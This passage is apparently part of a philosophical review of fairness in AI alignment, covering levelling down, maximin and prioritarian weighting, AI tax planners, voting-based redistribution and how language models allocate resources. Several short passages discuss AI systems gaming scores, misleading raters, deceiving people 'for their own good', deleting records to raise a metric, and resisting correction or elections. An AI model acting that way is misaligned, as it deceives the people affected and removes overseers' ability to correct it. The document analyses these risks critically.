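Many other fairness methods require some measure of performance to be the same for every group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines such methods for classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "at risk of cancer". Suppose a classifier detects 80% of cancers in one group and 60% in another. A developer can satisfy the requirement by making the classifier miss more cancers in the first group until it detects 60% in both.

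This is levelling down. Philosophers mostly argue about whether levelling down is good in even one respect, but here it means that doctors fail to treat real cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the practice "strict egalitarianism by default", because researchers who measure only the gap between groups adopt a strict form of egalitarianism, perhaps without intending to. They object that it harms people needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern and wastes a chance to help disadvantaged groups. It also conflicts with prioritarianism, sufficientism and forms of egalitarianism in which well-being matters as well as equality.

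One reply is that helping the worse-served group sometimes requires a loss to the better-served group. If a hospital can screen only a fixed number of people, detecting more cancers in one group may mean detecting fewer in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree, and object only to losses that help nobody. They also consider whether levelling down could be justified as a means of social change. They conclude that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and analysis needed to show this, and that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

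They propose a minimum detection rate for every group instead. If the minimum is 75%, developers must improve detection in the second group and can leave the first at 80%. This is clearly better than equalising at 60%, but a system usually detects more cancers by flagging more people, including healthy ones who then have unnecessary tests. Even with a minimum rate, someone has to decide how to weigh those tests against the extra cancers found.

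Maximin permits levelling down but does not require it, because it ranks (6, 10) and (6, 6) equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues solve this by choosing the option with the highest total among those that maximise the minimum. Measures of equality need more care because they can favour an outcome that is worse for every group. APPA switches off its adaptive weights when a "fairness index" shows that the groups' scores are nearly equal. That index would be 1 if every group scored 0.3, but 0.997 if half of them scored 0.8 and half 0.9. Srewa and colleagues avoid being misled by also reporting the average and lowest scores.

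### The worst-served are not always the worst-off

Maximin and prioritarianism concern how well people's lives go, but these training methods measure how well a model satisfies or predicts people's preferences. The American groups in the APPA experiments include men and people with incomes above $100,000. Among the eight groups that the paper plots for one model, men had the lowest score after training. APPA would give such a group extra weight because the model matches its survey answers badly, even if its members' lives are going well. By contrast, when Weidinger and colleagues' participants chose an assistant that helped the disadvantaged, they were choosing to help players with few trees.

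Suppose one person's well-being is at level 20 and a model adds 5, while another's is at level 90 and the model adds 1. A method that looks only at what the model adds would treat the second person as worse off and favour them. To give priority to the worst-off, a developer would need to know how people's lives are going apart from the model, which comparisons between answers do not show.

Even for a single user, a high reward may not mean a large benefit. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can encourage a model to mislead people, because raters judge an answer before they see its consequences. It proposes showing raters simulated consequences first, and models trained this way served users' underlying interests better. Song and colleagues add that people may not know exactly what they prefer. In their example, Alice picks her best route 90% of the time when she chooses from three, but always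 picks it once an algorithm removes the one that confuses her.

Perhaps some preferences should not count at all. If a group wants help harassing people and a model refuses, that group may have the lowest reward, and maximin training would then push the model towards helping. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable floor of objective standards first, and admits that this rules out many preferences people actually have. This seems right, but developers must then base the floor on a moral judgement that they cannot derive from the ratings.

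Different groups' rewards also lack a common zero. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference between two rewards matters, so we can add any number to all of one group's rewards without changing the predicted choices. If we add 6 to the minority's rewards in the earlier example, the minority gets 7 from detailed answers, 12 from medium ones and 15 from brief ones. Detailed answers then have the highest minimum, 7, although nobody's preferences have changed. To apply maximin, we need to know who is worse off than whom, and the comparisons don't give us that information.

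Researchers can fix the scale by convention. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at the welfare a random model would provide, and Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) calls it a mild assumption that each person's utilities span that whole range. That may be so for a theorem about voting, but the assumption is morally strong because it implies that a person who could lose their home through bad legal advice has no more at stake than someone who dislikes the advice's tone.

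Finally, the result depends on how researchers draw the groups. Suppose two models would give four people the following levels.

| Person | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 8 | 7 |
| Old, urban | 2 | 7 |
| Young, rural | 8 | 3 |
| Old, rural | 2 | 3 |

If we group people by age, the lowest group average is 2 under P and 5 under Q, so maximin favours Q. If we group them by where they live, the lowest average is 5 under P and 3 under Q, so maximin favours P. The averages by location don't show that two old people are at level 2 under P, because each shares a group with a young person at level 8. Maximin favours Q when applied to individuals.

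Brodkey and colleagues' method can protect the young, the old, urban people and rural people at once, because its groups can overlap. But it needs more data as the smallest group shrinks, so it cannot treat each individual as a group. Wojtowicz and colleagues protect individuals, but they need enough choices from each person to estimate what that person wants. Both methods leave out people who never rate an answer, and these may include many of the worst-off, such as those too poor to go online.

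## Could an AI that governs be told to raise the worst-off?

An AI system that set taxes or ran a benefits office would affect people's lives more directly than one that answers questions, and people would change their behaviour in response. Researchers have tested small versions of such systems in simulated economies and in games played for money.

### Tax planners in simulated economies

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set income tax for four or ten simulated agents. The agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The least skilled earn 10 coins per house and the most skilled up to 30. In each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner and the agents all learn by trial and error, so each side adapts to the other.

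Zheng and colleagues trained the planner separately on two objectives. One was the agents' average utility, weighted by the inverse of income, so that an agent with a quarter of another's income had four times the weight. The other was equality multiplied by total income. They compared the results with those of a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. With four agents, the planner scored over 8% higher than the formula on the first objective and over 12% higher on the second. With ten agents, it scored 2% and 8.6% higher.

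The formula did worse partly because it leaves out how one person's response to a tax affects others. When the rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The two least skilled agents then earned less, although neither was rich enough to pay that rate. A planner meant to help the worst-off has to predict such effects. An earlier paper, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality than in an untaxed market, with 11% less production.

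Later projects use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues simulated up to 100 workers with skills and backgrounds based on US census data. Each worker is a language model that decides how many hours to work, and another language model, the planner, sets the taxes. They report higher social welfare than under Saez's formula, and further gains when workers could vote to replace the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) also reports better results than Saez's formula, with more equality and little loss of productivity.

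Weighting utility by inverse income can lower an outcome's score when one person gains and no one loses, even though the method looks prioritarian. Suppose there is no tax, hours of work are fixed and utility is the square root of income. Two agents earn 10 and 90. Their weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score, which is the weighted sum of their utilities, is 3.80. If the richer agent's income rises to 1,000 and the poorer agent's stays at 10, the score falls to 3.44, because the richer agent's weight has dropped to about 0.01. Karten and colleagues' formula doesn't rescale the weights, so in this example even a rise in the poorer agent's income lowers the score.

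A prioritarian would avoid this by transforming each agent's utility and then adding up the results. The flaw may have done little harm in these simulations, where the planner controlled only tax rates. A system with more power could find many ways to raise its score by making people poorer.

### Letting people vote on the scheme

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI to win votes instead of giving it a theory of fairness. People played an investment game in groups of four. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in some games where all four received 10. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution scheme divided it among them. After ten rounds under each of two schemes, they voted for the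 one they wanted to play again.

The AI developed its scheme by training with neural networks that imitated earlier players. In the main experiment, with 2,508 participants, the scheme beat all three rivals.

| Rival scheme | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By how many coins each player paid in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By what fraction of their coins each player paid in | 54.5% |

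The AI's scheme was similar to the third rival, except that it returned almost nothing to players who paid in less than about half their coins. In the most unequal games, votes for the two did not reliably differ. The AI also won 63.3% of the vote against human referees whom the researchers had trained for about an hour.

The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. In unequal games, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the first AI's scheme.

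The second AI's scheme is not the best one under maximin either. Suppose one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each. If the richest player pays in nothing, the others' 6 coins grow to 9.6, or 3.2 each. If everyone pays in everything, the fund grows to 25.6, enough to return 10.6 to the richest player and 5 to each of the others. Full contribution is therefore better under maximin, even though the richest player receives the most. The second AI failed because it had learned from a poor model of how people behave, which would be a problem under any rule.

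The vote does not specially protect the worst-off. In the unequal games, the poorer players outnumbered the richest by three to one. If three players had started with 10 coins and one with 2, those three could have voted to leave the fourth with nothing from the fund. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that the AI's objective could include protections for minorities, much as laws do. They also say their results do not support "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention.

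### How language models share things out

An organisation might also hand such decisions to a general-purpose language model without giving it an explicit rule for weighing people's interests. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 language models divide tasks among 12 smaller ones of varying ability. Each task counted as a benefit to the model that received it. Giving tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for a given cost, but left the others with little to do.

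The researchers measured equality on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by output per unit of cost to get an overall score. The table compares some of the models with simple rules.

| Who chose the recipients | Equality | Output per unit of cost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest tasks | **0.959** | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
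| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Every model produced less equality than random choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency. But no model's output was higher than about 70, far below the 122 that a simple rule achieved. Much of the inequality therefore brought little extra output, and looks at least partly like the result of poor allocation rather than a preference for output over equality. The recipients were also not people, and a person with more tasks is probably not always better off.

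The models' choices were also easy to change. Threats or temptations in the instructions made them share more equally, and limits on the length of their answers made them share less equally. An official could not rely on a model to protect the worst-off if the model's priorities depended on how somebody worded a request.

A model that recommends redistribution might be following Rawls, maximising expected welfare or repeating familiar political language. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes tests to tell these apart. Researchers could describe imaginary groups with unfamiliar names, give each an income and a level of health, and see which group the model helps. They could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that gives priority to the worst-off should help whichever group is worst off.

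### Why a minimum is a fragile target

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel cites this case and warns that the highest-scoring outcome could be disastrous even when a measurable goal is almost right. The lowest level of well-being in a population is especially easy to get wrong, because it depends on a single person.

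Suppose a million people are all at level 50, and a survey measures each of them with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The lowest reading will be about 26, and a system that maximises the lowest reading will concentrate on someone who is no worse off than anybody else. If one person is really at 35, their reading has only about a one in thirty chance of being the lowest. Averaging 25 independent readings of each person would reduce the standard deviation to 1 and almost certainly reveal the person at 35, but it would require far more monitoring.

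A weighted sum also gives too much weight to people whose readings are mistakenly low, but usually by a limited amount. For a recipient who is really at 50 but has a lower reading, the table compares the weight a small gain gets with the weight it should get.

| Reading | 1 − e^(−w/100) | Square root | γ = 2 | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (random error) | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 3.7 times | Absolute priority |
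| 5 (false report) | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 100 times | Absolute priority |
| 0.05 (corrupted record) | 1.6 times | 32 times | A million times | Absolute priority |

The weighted sum is much safer than leximin only if its transformation function gives just a little extra weight to the worse-off. At γ = 2, one corrupted record can distort decisions almost as badly as under leximin.

People also have a reason to exaggerate their hardship if help goes to whoever seems worst off. Under leximin, someone at 50 who claims to be at 5 moves ahead of an honest person at 10, who then has to exaggerate too. Under the square root, the false claim gets only about 1.4 times the weight of the honest one. Zheng and colleagues observed a related kind of gaming, in which high-income agents learned to shift earnings between tax years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. The agents did not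 do this under a simplified version of the US federal tax, where rates rise with income.

Some people may be badly off in ways that no resources can change. If the worst-off person will be at level 5 whatever we do, maximin permits levelling everyone else down to 5, though leximin does not. If an enormous sum of money could raise that person from 5 to 5.001, both rules would require spending it on this. A prioritarian with γ = 2 would instead spend the money on someone at 50 if it could raise them by more than about 0.1.

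Maximin also requires much more surveillance than prioritarianism. A random sample of 10,000 people from a population of a million has only a 1% chance of including the worst-off person, so the system has to monitor everyone. The same sample gives a close estimate of the average square root of well-being, which may be all a government needs to compare two tax policies. A prioritarian system would also need personal information to direct help to particular individuals. Zheng and colleagues' planner had data on agents' incomes but not their skills, so it could not always distinguish an unskilled agent who worked hard from a skilled one who worked little. They expect that using richer data to set individual taxes would need robust public debate.

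A powerful system might also change the readings without improving anyone's life, for instance by deleting the worst-off person's record. It could even raise people's well-being in ways we should reject. *Position* argues that a system judged only by outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, because inflated hopes can make them happier or more persistent. A weighted sum has this problem too. (Either rule can also reward a system for preventing births, depending on how it treats changes in population.)

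Applying maximin to large groups, as Rawls did with his difference principle, can reduce some of these problems. If the errors are independent, averaging the readings of 10,000 people reduces the standard deviation of the error from 5 to 0.05, and no single false report matters much. But the group average can hide a person in severe need.

Another remedy is to weaken the optimisation. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed and which are potentially indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier. Such a system has less reason to search for the policy that most exploits a measurement error. The designer still has to decide how large the top tier should be.

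### Would people have to accept the ranking?

Even if engineers solved these problems and prioritarianism were correct, many people would still reject it. Following Rawls, Gabriel holds that reasonable people disagree about value, and that evidence and argument alone are unlikely to persuade them all of a true moral theory. If developers build one theory into a powerful AI system, they impose it on everyone who disagrees, and Gabriel thinks this could ultimately lead to domination.

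This objection applies equally to utilitarianism, and it does not rule out priority for the worst-off. Gabriel suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance might choose such a principle for AI. On a strong version, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. In a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel defended fair processes as the way to find principles for AI, on the grounds that developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect. In another essay, Gabriel argues that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, which requires particular attention to the worst-off. A society could therefore give priority to the worst-off through a process its members accept.

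One reply is that every governing system already weights people's interests in some way. A tax code determines how much the rich must give up for the poor, and so does a decision to have no taxes. In Zheng and colleagues' results, Saez's formula always did better than the simplified US tax when measured by income-weighted utility, but often did worse when measured by equality multiplied by total income, so we can't say which tax is better without deciding what to value.

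Existing methods of training AI have the same difficulty. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a written constitution all fail to make an AI system's morally controversial outputs legitimate. *Position* adds that explicit principles can be easier to challenge than the norms hidden in raters' choices. If an AI system's value of γ were published, the public could at least criticise that weighting.

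No system can be neutral, as the reply says, but people can accept a government without thinking it neutral. Voters can replace a parliament that sets taxes they dislike, and the next parliament can change the rates. They would have no such remedy against an AI system that pursued a fixed ranking and could resist correction. It might even treat an election as a threat to the worst-off, if the likely winners cared less about them. Neuman similarly argues that staying in operation and gaining resources may serve a system's long-term objectives, which would make the system another interested party. Neuman also denies that a language model can make a distribution legitimate by recommending it. Acceptance is most needed when a system's power is wide and hard to reverse.

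### Roles, norms and aspirations

Some researchers doubt that any single ranking should guide AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject one powerful system that maximises everyone's combined preferences. They argue that the calculations would be intractable, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartially benevolent system, and that so much centralised power would probably serve its creators' values. They propose many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. For example, an assistant should help its user without harming others, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

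Prioritarianism can still have a place in this approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the people most affected by a harm more say in judgements about it, partly because they often know more about it. But they warn against confusing a useful procedure with a standard of what is right. A utilitarian could favour the same procedure because it leads to better-informed decisions.

The main difficulty is that the worst-off often have little bargaining power, and animals and future people cannot negotiate at all. If a company and a destitute community negotiate over an AI system, the company can usually walk away more easily, and an agreement that benefits both may still give the community very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and consider requiring a fair starting point or asking what people would hypothetically agree to. But we then need to decide what makes a starting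 point fair, and priority for the worst-off is one possible answer.

*Position* (2026) objects that a negotiation can endorse bad values if the people taking part hold them. It proposes aligning AI with what people aspire to instead of what they currently prefer. The AI should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. These limits would stop it from lying to the worst-off or taking bribes at their expense, but would not require it to help them, since an honest and competent AI could lawfully administer a tax system that left the poor destitute. *Position* also treats many conflicts of value as legitimate trade-offs that AI systems may make differently for different populations, and how much priority to give the worst-off is presumably one of them.

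Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that developers must align institutions and AI systems together. In their example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement on a social media platform, then a count of daily users and finally quarterly revenue. An instruction to help the worst-off could similarly become a target for a survey score, and then for the number of benefit claims that an office closes. Edelman and colleagues propose richer models of value that record why something matters to people, though they admit that these are still mostly theoretical. Such models might help an AI system notice that closing claims isn't the goal, but they wouldn't settle how much one person's loss should count against another's gain.

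### Combining priority with other principles

Measurement errors and false reports do less damage to a guaranteed floor than to a minimum that the system must keep raising. In the population where everyone is at 50, a floor of 20 would hardly ever produce a false alarm, because a reading would have to be wrong by six standard deviations. A floor of 45 would wrongly place about 159,000 people below it. People could still gain by reporting falsely, but someone who claimed to be at 5 could ask only for enough help to reach the floor. The floor therefore works best when it is well below most people's level, but this gives up some of the priority that a prioritarian would want for people just above it.

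If some people cannot reach the floor whatever anyone does, no policy satisfies the rule. It would be more practical to guarantee things that a government can provide, such as food, shelter, health care and education. Officials could then check whether people had access to them without measuring everyone's well-being. Gabriel notes that international law already recognises rights to such goods, but that these rights have much less support in practice than rights against harm.

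Rights against harm could also forbid an AI system to imprison innocent people, deceive the public or monitor private conversations, even if doing so would help the worst-off. But Gabriel doubts that such rights will be easy to guarantee in systems that learn by optimisation. The most promising methods require designers to specify every constraint in advance, and even then the system tends to respect them only approximately. Rights against harm also don't determine what the system should aim for when several policies respect them all.

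Priority to the worst-off could therefore be one consideration among several in choosing between permissible policies. An AI system might predict how several tax plans would affect people at different levels of well-being, rank the plans for a range of γ values and leave the choice to elected officials. A mistake about one person's well-being would then rarely change the result, and voters could still reject the weighting. But officials could mention the worst-off in every decision and never let their interests change the result. A floor set in law reduces this risk, because officials cannot weigh it against other goals each time they choose a policy.

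These principles can still conflict. A right to privacy may prevent an AI system from finding everyone who falls below the floor, especially people who are too ill or frightened to ask for help. If privacy takes priority, some of the worst-off will go without help, but if the floor does, the system may monitor everyone to find them. A sensible compromise is to offer help openly and pay trusted people to look for those who need it, accepting that they will miss some. But the public should make that decision before the system starts work.
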